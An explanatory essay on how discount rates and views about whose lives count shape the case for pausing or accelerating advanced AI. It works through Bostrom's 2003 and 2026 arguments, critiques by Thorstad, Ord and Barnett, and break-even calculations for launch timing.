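# Discounting future lives in arguments over pausing or accelerating advanced AI

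## What a delay costs, what it buys, and where discounting enters

Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. Governments do it when they compare the cost of a railway today with the journeys people will make on it in forty years. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the 1920s over whether it is acceptable to discount human lives too, and the question now bears on how quickly to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Systems far more capable than people might cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing. If so, each year of delay means deaths they could have prevented. But they might also kill everyone, and a year spent making them safer could then save more people than any medicine has. Weighing the deaths from a delay against the lives it might save depends partly on facts about AI, and partly on how much weight people give to lives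 that are far in the future or have not begun.

Most models of whether to pause or accelerate advanced AI treat its large-scale deployment as a single event, the launch. A pause is a deliberate delay of development or launch, meant to reduce the extinction risk at launch, which is the probability that the launch kills everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concedes that there may be no single launch and that deployment may spread through the economy gradually, but he keeps the simplification because it makes the trade-off easier to see.

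### The deaths on each side

Bostrom puts the toll of a world without such AI at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. That is now slightly low. Statistics Times (2025), using the 2024 revision of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, lists 62.4 million deaths in 2024 (170,930 a day) and 63.6 million in 2026 (174,349 a day). Figures after 2023 are projections. *All countries*, a table of the same projections from the French demographic institute INED, gives a 2026 world population of 8.30 billion and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000. The toll is projected to rise for decades as the population ages, reaching about 92 million a year in 2050, so a year's delay in the 2040s would mean more deaths than a year's delay now.

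Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk at launch amounts to 83 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who ordinarily die in sixteen months. If a year of extra safety work lowered the risk from 20% to 19%, it would save more living people in expectation than die during that year, but lowering the risk only to 19.5% would not. This comparison counts only deaths among people now alive. It leaves out how many years each person loses and everyone not yet born, and it attributes every death during the delay to the delay.

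That last assumption overstates the loss from a pause, because some people would die even after a successful launch. Bostrom assumes that mortality would then fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 1 in 1,400 a year. At that rate, a population of 8.3 billion would still lose about 6 million people annually, which leaves about 58 million deaths a year that a launch could prevent. If the launch also carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected loss from a year's delay drops to about 46 million lives.

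Bostrom doesn't expect AI systems just short of launch level to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach the whole world. Some of that lag would presumably remain after a launch. Suppose cures take five years to reach people. Those who die during a one-year pause would then have died anyway. The deaths caused by the pause would be among people who would have been treated in year five but now have to wait until year six. The pause causes about as many deaths as it would without the lag, but different people die, and they die later, which matters to anyone who discounts future lives.

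The effects of a pause also depend heavily on what it covers. Bostrom allows that an anti-ageing breakthrough could come from weaker AI, from specialised applications that don't require full deployment, or from ordinary medical research. A pause that let all of these continue would lead to fewer deaths than one that stopped them. If a rival developer ignored the pause, it might barely delay the launch, causing few additional deaths but also doing little to improve safety.

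### Pure time preference and the other reasons to discount

Several different things go into a discount rate, and only one of them is a judgement about the worth of later lives as such. The British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, the Green Book, has the merit of listing them separately. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report that the Treasury commissioned, set out the formula behind its long-standing rate of 3.5% a year:

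r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

δ is the rate of pure time preference, the fixed percentage by which a benefit counts for less each year only because it comes later. The middle term is the wealth effect, where g is the yearly growth of consumption per head and μ measures how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If people in 2076 are much better off than people today, another pound will do less for them. That is a reason to discount pounds, but it has no bearing on whether their deaths matter less. The Green Book has long used a lower rate for health, 1.5%, which is the same formula without the wealth effect. Freeman and Groom want to abolish the separate rate, but only because officials can get the same result by letting the monetary value of health grow by about 2% a year.

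The L mainly represents catastrophe risk, the chance that something wipes out the benefit before anyone enjoys it. Because this is a probability, someone with no time preference would still allow for it. If humanity had a 1% chance of ending each year, there would be only a 37% chance that anyone would be alive to receive a benefit a century from now. Bostrom also separates risk from time preference for individuals. He includes the chance of dying before a benefit arrives in his mortality figures, so the discount rate in his model reflects only pure time preference.

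Official discount rates start at about 3%. Freeman and Groom recommended 3% for the first thirty years and lower rates after that, and the British government has since cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). The Treasury announced the cut on 4 September (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). American agencies must use both 3% and 7% under Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, but the White House budget office withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

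None of these numbers is a rate of pure time preference. Freeman and Groom thought that either zero or 0.5% was plausible for that component, and left it at 0.5%. Bostrom uses 1.5%, 3% and 5% as low, medium and high rates of pure time preference, so even his low figure is three times the British one. Anyone who takes 3% from a treasury manual and applies it to lives is mostly importing assumptions about economic growth and investment risk. Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard rate for "transformational" projects, or for effects more than 125 years away, and ask for an explicit analysis of welfare instead. The launch of AI far more capable than people is probably as clear a case of a transformational project as any.

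The size of the rate matters enormously because it compounds. A life t years away gets a weight of 1/(1 + rate)^t, where a life today has a weight of 1:

| Years from now | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 23% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.00004% |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today outweighs 19 deaths a century from now, or 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. At 0.1%, it does not outweigh two deaths 500 years from now.

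The main argument for a positive discount rate is that people discount the future themselves. A government acts for its citizens, who care more about next year than about the next century, and a planner who ignores this replaces their preferences with the planner's own ethics. But the evidence doesn't make clear which rate to use. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of about 33% a year, whereas macroeconomists typically use about 5% in their models. A planner who used 33% would give a life fifty years from now less than a millionth of the weight of a life today.

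One objection to a pure time preference is that when people live has no bearing on how much their suffering matters. A child who dies of burns in 2126 suffers as much as a child who dies of them this year. Someone who spends a pension early is making a choice about their own life, but a pure time preference across generations lets living people give less weight to others, who have no say in it. The research centre CETEx recommended a rate of zero in its submission to the Treasury's review. The experiments on impatience do little to answer this objection because they mostly measure how people treat their own money and health.

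### Whose lives count

The discount rate sets how much weight later lives get, but people who agree on it can still disagree about whether a life that might never begin counts at all.

On the total view, every life counts equally, including lives that will exist only if humanity survives. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 132 million births for 2025. If births continued at that rate for a thousand years, 132 billion people would be born, about sixteen for each person now alive. An AI launch that killed everyone tomorrow would cut short 8.3 billion lives and prevent those 132 billion, and on the total view the second loss is much larger.

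On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. These models usually count only people alive today, though some versions also count people who will be born whatever anyone decides. Suppose a pause of 120 years would reduce the extinction risk at launch from 20% to zero. Almost everyone now alive would die before it ended. An immediate launch, with an 80% chance of a far longer life, is better for them, so this view favors launching now, however many people would have lived in the safe world after the pause. Bostrom takes this perspective in his 2026 paper and leaves the wider one for later work.

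Discounting can bring the two views closer together. If the 132 million births a year continue forever, a pure time preference of 3% gives them all the combined weight of 4.4 billion lives beginning today (132 million divided by 0.03), about half the present population. Someone who holds the total view and discounts at 3% therefore gives all future generations together less weight than the people now alive. At 0.1%, the combined weight is 132 billion lives.

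### The break-even rule

With these pieces it is possible to work out how much safety a year of waiting has to buy. Let s(t) be the chance of surviving a launch at time t, which is one minus the extinction risk at launch. Let V be the value of everything that follows a successful launch, and suppose it is so large that welfare before the launch hardly matters beside it. Three things eat away at the prize while people wait:

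- the discount rate on welfare, ρ;
- the background extinction risk, x, which is the yearly chance that something other than the launch destroys humanity, and which a successful launch would remove;
- the death rate, m, of the people who count, if only those alive today do. On the total view m is zero.

Seen from today, a launch at time t is then worth

W(t) = V · s(t) · e^(−(ρ + x + m)t)

Waiting pays for as long as W is still rising. Dividing the derivative of W by W itself gives

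W′/W = s′/s − (ρ + x + m)

so another year of waiting pays when

s′/s > ρ + x + m

The left side is the proportional yearly rise in the chance of surviving the launch. The right side is the break-even rate.

The death rate drops out on the total view because, although people die during a pause, others are born who can enjoy the world after the launch just as well. Growiec and Prettner find the same split in a model of impatience. In their model, a purely selfish person discounts the future at their own death rate plus the risk of human extinction, while a family line of constant size, in which births make up for deaths, discounts at the extinction risk alone.

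V cancels out of the rule, so once the future after a launch is good enough to far outweigh the present, making it ten times better gives no further reason either to hurry or to wait. The rule also depends on the proportional rise in the chance of survival. Two percentage points of extra safety are therefore worth much more when they lift that chance from 10% to 12%, a rise of a fifth, than when they lift it from 90% to 92%, a rise of about 2%.

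For an example, take an extinction risk at launch of 20% and a rate of safety progress of 10%, meaning that each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk. One year brings the risk down to 18%. The chance of survival goes from 80% to 82%, a proportional rise of 2.5%. Let the background extinction risk be 0.1% a year, purely for illustration. The rise gets smaller every year as the risk shrinks, so even those who should wait should stop at some point:

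| Who counts, and how | Break-even rate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no discounting | 0.1% | 29 years |
| Everyone, discounted at 1% | 1.1% | 7 years |
| Everyone, discounted at 3% | 3.1% | none |
| People alive today, no discounting, death rate 0.77% | 0.87% | 9 years |
| People alive today, no discounting, death rate 2.5% | 2.6% | none |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. The best launch date shifts by almost three decades solely because of differences in values, except in the last two rows, where the difference comes entirely from the death rate.

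The lower of those death rates is the UN's. Bostrom gets the higher one by assuming that the average person has 40 years left to live and converting this into a constant yearly risk of 1 in 40. Taken literally, his rate implies about 207 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the UN's figure. The real rate starts low because the world's population is fairly young, and it rises as the people now alive grow old. A wait of several decades therefore needs a rate nearer to Bostrom's, and the nine years in the table are somewhat too many. For a pause of a year or two, the UN's 0.77% is much closer to the real rate, and Bostrom's constant rate overstates the deaths.

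The rule also agrees with a limit that Bostrom derives by another route. If the extinction risk p shrinks at a continuous rate r, then s′/s equals rp/(1 − p). Leaving out background extinction risk, as he does, waiting pays when

p > (m + ρ) / (m + ρ + r)

and this is the threshold he reaches when he lets life after the launch become infinitely good. With his death rate of 2.5%, a pure time preference of 3% and safety progress of 10% a year, it comes to about 34%. Below that level of risk his model favours launching at once.

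All of this depends on V being very large compared with the value of life before the launch. If life after the launch is longer but each year is no better than a year before it, the years spent waiting also have value, and for someone who discounts heavily, those years are a large part of what is at stake. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if the chance of survival rises more slowly than the break-even rate.

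## Bostrom's 2003 argument: without discounting, safety outweighs speed

The case for waiting is strongest when the future after a launch is enormous and nobody discounts it. Bostrom (2003) examined that case in *Astronomical Waste*, more than twenty years before he modelled the launch date. The paper is about technology in general and delays in settling space, and it hardly mentions AI. But its reasoning also applies to a pause, and people who want a slower or a faster launch still argue about it.

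### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom starts by estimating how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has roughly 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have already outlined, the resources of one star could drive about 10^42 computing operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. If computers can run minds like ours, the supercluster has room for

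10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

simulated people at a time. At a century per life, that makes 10^38 lives a century. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay costs around 10^29 lives, after some generous rounding.

Bostrom's more cautious estimate leaves out simulated minds and allows 10^10 biological people per star. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay loses more than 10^13 potential lives, compared with the roughly two people who actually die each second.

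This seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, could add at least ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the present population, by bringing settlement forward one second. Few charities could do as much good. Bostrom thinks many non-utilitarians should agree about the size of the loss, provided they add up value across people and don't care when it occurs. He also assumes that the lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think lives today are.

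### One percentage point for ten million years

Humanity could lose those lives through delay or by never settling space at all. Bostrom calls a danger an existential risk if it could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He says cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Bostrom does not show his calculation, remarking only that galaxies last for billions of years, but it is easy to fill in. If the settled future would last a billion years, with the same value in each year, and end on a fixed date, a delay of d years would lose d/1,000,000,000 of the total value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would gain 1/100 of it. The loss equals the gain when d is 10 million.

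That is slightly too low, because a delay costs nothing in the cases where humanity dies out anyway. With s for the chance of survival and T for the length of the future, the longest delay worth accepting solves

s · T = (s + 0.01) · (T − d), so d = 0.01 · T / (s + 0.01)

If the extra point raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, d is 12.3 million years.

As in the break-even rule, the number of lives lost per second of delay cancels out, so the result is the same whether that number is 10^29 or 10^13. Only the length of the future matters. If humanity could expect just a million years, a typical lifespan for a species, a percentage point would still be worth about 12,000 years of delay. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* gets a longer figure from the rate at which the universe's usable resources shrink. Because the universe is over 10 billion years old, that rate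 is probably no more than about one part in 10 billion a year, which would make a percentage point worth about 100 million years of delay.

Bostrom argues that the delays people can actually cause last years or decades, which is negligible next to a billion years. An increase of less than one part in 100 million in the chance of survival would justify a ten-year pause. He concludes that a utilitarian can replace "maximise expected welfare" with "minimise existential risk". By the same arithmetic, a pause would be wrong if it raised the risk by an equally tiny amount, say by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. So someone who takes the total view and doesn't discount should judge a pause almost entirely by whether it makes survival more likely.

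### What a discount rate does to the trade

Bostrom remarks that "some degree of time-discounting" would not change his conclusion. He says this before he introduces existential risk, so he must mean the conclusion that delay wastes an enormous amount of value. Readers could easily think he also means the conclusion that safety takes priority over speed, but the effect of discounting on each conclusion needs to be tested separately.

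If people could finish settling the supercluster in 1,000 years, a discount rate of 1% a year would shrink the cautious figure of 10^13 lives lost a second to the equivalent of 480 million today, which is still vast. A rate of 3% would shrink it to about 1.5, fewer than the two people who die each second now. But settling it that fast is physically impossible, because the supercluster is on the order of 100 million light years across, and even a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light would need tens of millions of years to reach most of it. At 0.1% a year, the weight of a life 10 million years away is one divided by a number with more than 4,000 digits, so small that multiplying it by 10^29 instead of 10^13 makes no difference. The loss that remains comes from the nearest stars. The total stays close to Bostrom's figures only if the rate is around a millionth a year or less. *The discount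 rate is not zero*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes the philosopher Christian Tarsney's observation that any positive rate "eventually wins".

The priority of safety does worse. Under the break-even rule, the longest delay worth accepting for one extra percentage point is ln((s + 0.01)/s) divided by the discount rate:

| Discount rate a year | Survival rises from 80% to 81% | Survival rises from 99% to 100% |
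|---|---|---|
| None (billion-year future) | 12.3 million years | 10 million years |
| 0.0001% | 12,400 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.01% | 124 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 12 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 15 months | 12 months |
| 3% | 5 months | 4 months |

Without discounting, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future's value. At an annual discount rate of 0.1%, it loses a thousandth. Discounting has less effect on the value of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point, because extinction at launch would destroy the near future as well as the far future. So a rate that most economists would call negligible shortens the delay worth accepting for that cut from about ten million years to about ten, which a government might actually have to consider. At 1%, someone who counts all future generations would accept about as long a delay as someone who only compares the 83 million expected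 deaths the cut would prevent with the yearly death toll.

Safety can still outweigh speed at these discount rates. At a 1% rate, a one-year pause that lowers the risk by two percentage points is worthwhile. But not every reduction in risk outweighs every realistic gain in speed, so the advice to ignore the losses from a pause no longer holds.

The main question is therefore whether to discount at all, which Bostrom doesn't quite settle. He notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting for moral goods, but doubts that they can avoid compromising if their actions might affect infinitely many people, a possibility he sets aside. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (2024) defends a declining concern for future wellbeing. It argues partly from special duties, partly from the unsettled existence of future people, and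 partly from the fact that people can affect the universe in only one direction of time, which bears on how to share out moral concern fairly. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord rejects pure time preference and cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit reached someone else, such as their children or later generations. These experiments are better evidence here than those on people's impatience with their own money. The special duties Beard and Kaczmarek appeal to seem to support favouring people close to us, but it isn't obvious why that favour should keep shrinking by a fixed percentage for a million years.

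### Living people who might see the benefits

Bostrom devotes a section of the 2003 paper to utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. He first defines this view as covering people alive now and people who will come to exist. In a footnote, he excludes nearly all of the second group, because almost any important decision changes which sperm meets which egg, and so which people are born. Today's decisions therefore rarely make future people better or worse off, since those people would otherwise never exist.

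This view's recommendations depend on whether anyone now alive could live to see space settled. If nobody could, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom considers that loss similar in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk is very important but doesn't override every other concern. Such a utilitarian should then work on whichever problem she can do the most good on.

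He thinks it would be overconfident, though, to give less than about a 1% chance to breakthroughs that let some people alive today survive that long, given the poor record of technological forecasts. Those people might gain a great deal. He grants that extra wealth does little for someone already rich, but advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why the value of those should level off. A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth 10 million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years an average person stands to lose.

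With so much to gain, extinction is a disaster for the living, but so is dying of old age shortly before the breakthrough. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh both risks, and Bostrom says this should lead her to emphasise speed. If 0.77% of living people die each year, the break-even rule implies that, on her view, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of about 19 months. On the total view, without discounting, the same increase is worth a delay of 12.3 million years. In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Bostrom summarises the earlier result as showing that very long delays can "theoretically" be best from an impersonal point of view.

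### If the danger never ends

The 10-million-year trade assumes that once humanity is past the danger, it lasts for a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asks what happens if the danger returns every century. In his simplest model, each century has the same value v and carries the same extinction risk r, so the expected future is worth

v · (1 − r) / r

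If the existential risk is 20% in every century, humanity's expected future is only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01/r centuries, where r is the risk per century, or five years. On Bostrom's assumptions, the same cut adds 10 million years.

Assuming that the future improves over time raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. Thorstad considers value that grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% a century, and 75 billion times if it is 0.02%. Making one century safer is therefore worth less when the risk per century is higher.

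Someone who thinks the risk is high now can avoid this conclusion by arguing that it will soon fall permanently. Thorstad calls this idea the "time of perils", a term he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad considers whether growing wisdom, growing wealth or settlements on other planets will lower the risk, and finds the arguments inconclusive. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will lower it.

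*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, argues that superintelligence is a danger people face only once, and that if it goes well, a benign superintelligence might neutralise the other threats. That seems right, but Bostrom's figure also requires an extraordinarily low risk after the launch. For humanity to expect another billion years, that risk has to average about one in 10 million a century. At 0.1% a century, cutting the risk at launch by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 1,000 years. That is one ten-thousandth of his figure, though still far longer than any pause under discussion.

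The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has replied that the time of perils needn't be probable. Even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, so calling the arguments inconclusive doesn't refute anything. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that 1% shouldn't be assumed by default. The hypothesis requires that risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He isn't sure the combination deserves even one chance in 100,000. Yetter-Chappell objected in the comments that the original paper had argued only that the case was inconclusive, not that the probability was negligible. He is right about that, and Thorstad has elsewhere granted that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version can be enough, on many assumptions,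 to make reducing the risk astronomically valuable. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion years adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth ten years, even if no future year is better than this one.

Much of this dispute is about whether reducing extinction risk does more good than, say, fighting poverty. It matters less to the choice between safety and speed, because a low chance of reaching a long future reduces the expected loss from delay as well as the expected gain from safety. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next ten centuries and zero for a billion years after that. Humanity's chance of getting through is 10.7%, and raising this century's survival from 80% to 81% lifts it only to 10.9%. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, warns against confusing the risk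 in one period with the risk over the whole future. But a delay in settling space also matters only if humanity gets through, so the longest delay worth accepting for that extra point is still 12.3 million years. It is far shorter if the risk never ends, or if the launch is what would end it. In the second case, each year of waiting prolongs the danger, and at 20% a century the extra point justifies a delay of less than six years.

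### When getting there sooner leaves a lasting gain

In the argument so far, any delay loses some value, but Ord's framework shows that this depends on how humanity ends. He plots the value of civilisation at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve a year to the left.

If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level. The gain is the final yearly value minus the present one. If progress itself brings the end, say through a weapon that people will discover sooner or later, the end also comes a year earlier. The advance then only removes a year at today's level, and a delay would add one. Historians can show that progress has made lives better, but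 Ord points out in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that we can't infer from this which kind of ending to expect.

The gain from survival grows with the length of the future, unlike the gain from faster progress. For a civilisation that lasts a million years at a steady high level, Ord estimates that bringing progress forward by a year is about as good as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term, and he thinks the second is much easier to achieve. Bostrom makes the same comparison for a longer future.

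Ord's doubt about whether progress is good at all is easier to answer on Bostrom's assumptions than on more modest ones. Ord calculates that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, an advance is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. With 10^23 people in the supercluster instead of 8.3 billion on Earth, the final years would be about 10^13 times as good for someone who simply adds up lives, and a chance of one in ten trillion would be enough. Someone who doubts that more people make the world better can't use this answer.

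Discounting gives another argument for speed, because good things count for more when they come early. Ord accepts the arithmetic but finds the argument troubling. If progress does hasten the end, the argument justifies progress only by giving little weight to the people who die then.

### If AI replaced humanity

Bostrom's argument works only if extinction would leave the universe empty, or at least much poorer. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks this is true of extinction by asteroid but not by AI. AI systems capable of killing everyone would presumably survive, build a civilisation and spread through space. Eight billion people would have died, which Barnett calls an absolute disaster, but intelligent life from Earth would still have a future.

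Barnett describes the 2003 argument as being about the end of all intelligent life, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a drastic and permanent loss of potential. An AI civilisation that felt nothing would count as such a loss. Barnett sees no reason to think that only biological brains can have experiences, and Bostrom can hardly disagree, since his figure of 10^29 lives a second counts simulated people. But a civilisation of conscious AIs could still be a drastic loss of potential if their lives weren't worth much.

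Even a small difference in value between the two futures could justify a long delay. If an AI civilisation were worth 99% as much as a human one, with a billion years at stake and an 80% chance of a successful launch, one percentage point of safety would still be worth about 100,000 years of delay. For it to be worth only ten years, the difference would have to be about one part in a million. Barnett's better argument is that nobody can predict the size of the difference, or even which future would be better. He says a pause might merely postpone a takeover by AI, and that its defenders need to show it would improve the far future permanently and predictably. If they can't, the expected difference might be close to zero, and then the billion years cancel out of the comparison.

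That leaves the effect on people alive now. On that basis, Barnett would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by one. A rough count of deaths supports both judgments. Lowering the risk by ten points would prevent 830 million expected deaths, while about 64 million people would die during the year of waiting. Lowering it by one point would prevent 83 million, while Barnett expects "nearly a billion" deaths in a decade. UN projections suggest nearer 700 million, which is still far more than 83 million.

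## Bostrom's 2026 model: the best launch date for people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also leaves out the far future and asks which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. The answer depends on how dangerous a launch would be now, how quickly safety work reduces the danger, and how many people die before the launch.

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build advanced AI to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and over time those chances add up to near-certain death. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may help, unless the patient dies first. Opponents of advanced AI often compare building it to Russian roulette, which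 Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play goes home safe. The surgery analogy is weaker on consent, since a patient agrees to the operation and risks only one life.

Besides future generations, the paper excludes what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these matter but would obscure simpler points. In a note at the top of the web version, he says that the analysis including future generations "might never get done". The models also assume that a launch either kills everyone at once or gives everyone a much longer life.

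### Launching now or never

In the simplest version, people must launch immediately or give up on superintelligence for good. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left. This is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. After a successful launch, with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, everyone could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

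(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit rises to 98.6% if each year after the launch is twice as good as a year before it, and to 99.7% if each year is ten times as good.

These limits are high mainly because 1,400 years is so long. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked the 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Another reader asked what would happen if only billionaires got the longer lives. The average would then barely change. If a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, a launch would raise average life expectancy only if the extinction risk were below 77%. If only one person in a hundred got 1,400 years, the limit would be 25%.

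In the discussion under the web version, Bostrom denied that the calculation makes a 97% risk "acceptable". It shows only that life expectancy goes up. It does not account for how the gains are distributed, whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth, or the option of launching later, when the risk is lower.

### Choosing a date

The next version lets the date vary. Background mortality is m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The extinction risk at launch starts at p₀ and shrinks by the same fraction g every year, so that at time t it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Safety progress of 10% a year gives r = 0.105. If the launch happens at time t, a person alive today can expect to live

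E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance of surviving it, times 1,400 years.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting, and the time it takes to get there:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

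If the starting risk is already below p*, the best date is today.

With 10% safety progress, p* is 18.6%. Risk takes 0.7 years to fall to that level from 20%, and 9.4 years from 50%. A higher starting risk therefore lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk at launch.

At a risk of 20%, safety work adds to the average person's expected life at a rate of 29.5 years for each year of waiting. Ordinary deaths subtract 28 years, and the year spent waiting is itself a year of life, so the net gain is 2.5 years. That is small next to a total expected life of 1,120 years, so getting the date somewhat wrong matters little. Waiting three years instead of the optimal eight months would reduce expected life by about eight years, or less than 1%. Launching too early when the risk is high is much worse. At a starting risk of 50%, expected life is 700 years with an immediate launch and 910 years with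 a launch on the best date.

Rerunning the model each year gives a shorter wait each time, because the risk falls between runs. For someone who starts at a 50% risk, the recommended wait is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years when they rerun the model a year later. One reader had worried that the answer would stay the same every year, so that the launch would never happen.

These are the best waits for a range of starting risks:

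| Yearly safety progress | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

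The 31 years is a correction of the 14.3 in Bostrom's table. A reader who coded the model got 31.4, which matches the formula.

An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is slow, a year of waiting loses more life than it saves. For any wait to be worthwhile, safety has to improve by at least 9.2% a year at a starting risk of 20%, and by at least 2.3% a year at 50%. When progress is very fast, the safety work is soon finished and further waiting brings no benefit. The best wait is longest at rates in between, but it never exceeds about 3.3 years from a starting risk of 20%, or about 9.6 years from 50%.

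The 1,400-year figure affects the best launch date much less than it affects the choice between launching now and never launching. If people could live forever after a launch, the best wait at 10% progress would fall from eight months to five for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 years to 9.1 for a starting risk of 50%. But if the launch only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the best wait for a starting risk of 20% would be almost 11 years.

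### A death rate too high for short pauses

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which is about three times too high at first. This doesn't matter for a choice between launching now and never launching, because only the average remaining lifespan affects that choice. For a pause, it also matters when people die. At his rate, a tenth of the people now alive would be dead in just over four years, compared with about twelve years on UN projections.

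Bostrom doesn't discuss this, and nobody in the long discussion under the web version raised it, so the corrected figures below are new calculations and not results from his paper. The formula for p* still works if the death rate changes over time, provided m₀ is the rate at the moment of the decision. Suppose that yearly deaths rise in a straight line from 64 million in 2026 to 92 million in 2050, in line with UN projections. Counting all of them as deaths of people alive today slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because some will be children born later. Even so, the best waits at 10% safety progress become much longer:

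| Starting risk | Best wait at a constant 1 in 40 | Best wait with projected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 16 years |

In the 20% case, the extra wait lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 8% and adds roughly 70 years to the average person's expected life. So even someone who cares only about people alive today, and doesn't discount, has reason to accept a pause of several years at a risk where Bostrom's table gives a wait of only eight months. This depends on safety improving by 10% every year for nine years, which is a lot to assume. If progress stopped after two years, there would be no reason to wait any longer.

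### When the finished system makes safety work easier

The models so far assume that safety improves at a constant rate and that people could launch today. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a version with two phases. Before the system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways in which it fails and use its own abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, where the system is ready now, a starting risk of 20% falls like this:

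| Time since the system was ready | Yearly safety progress | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

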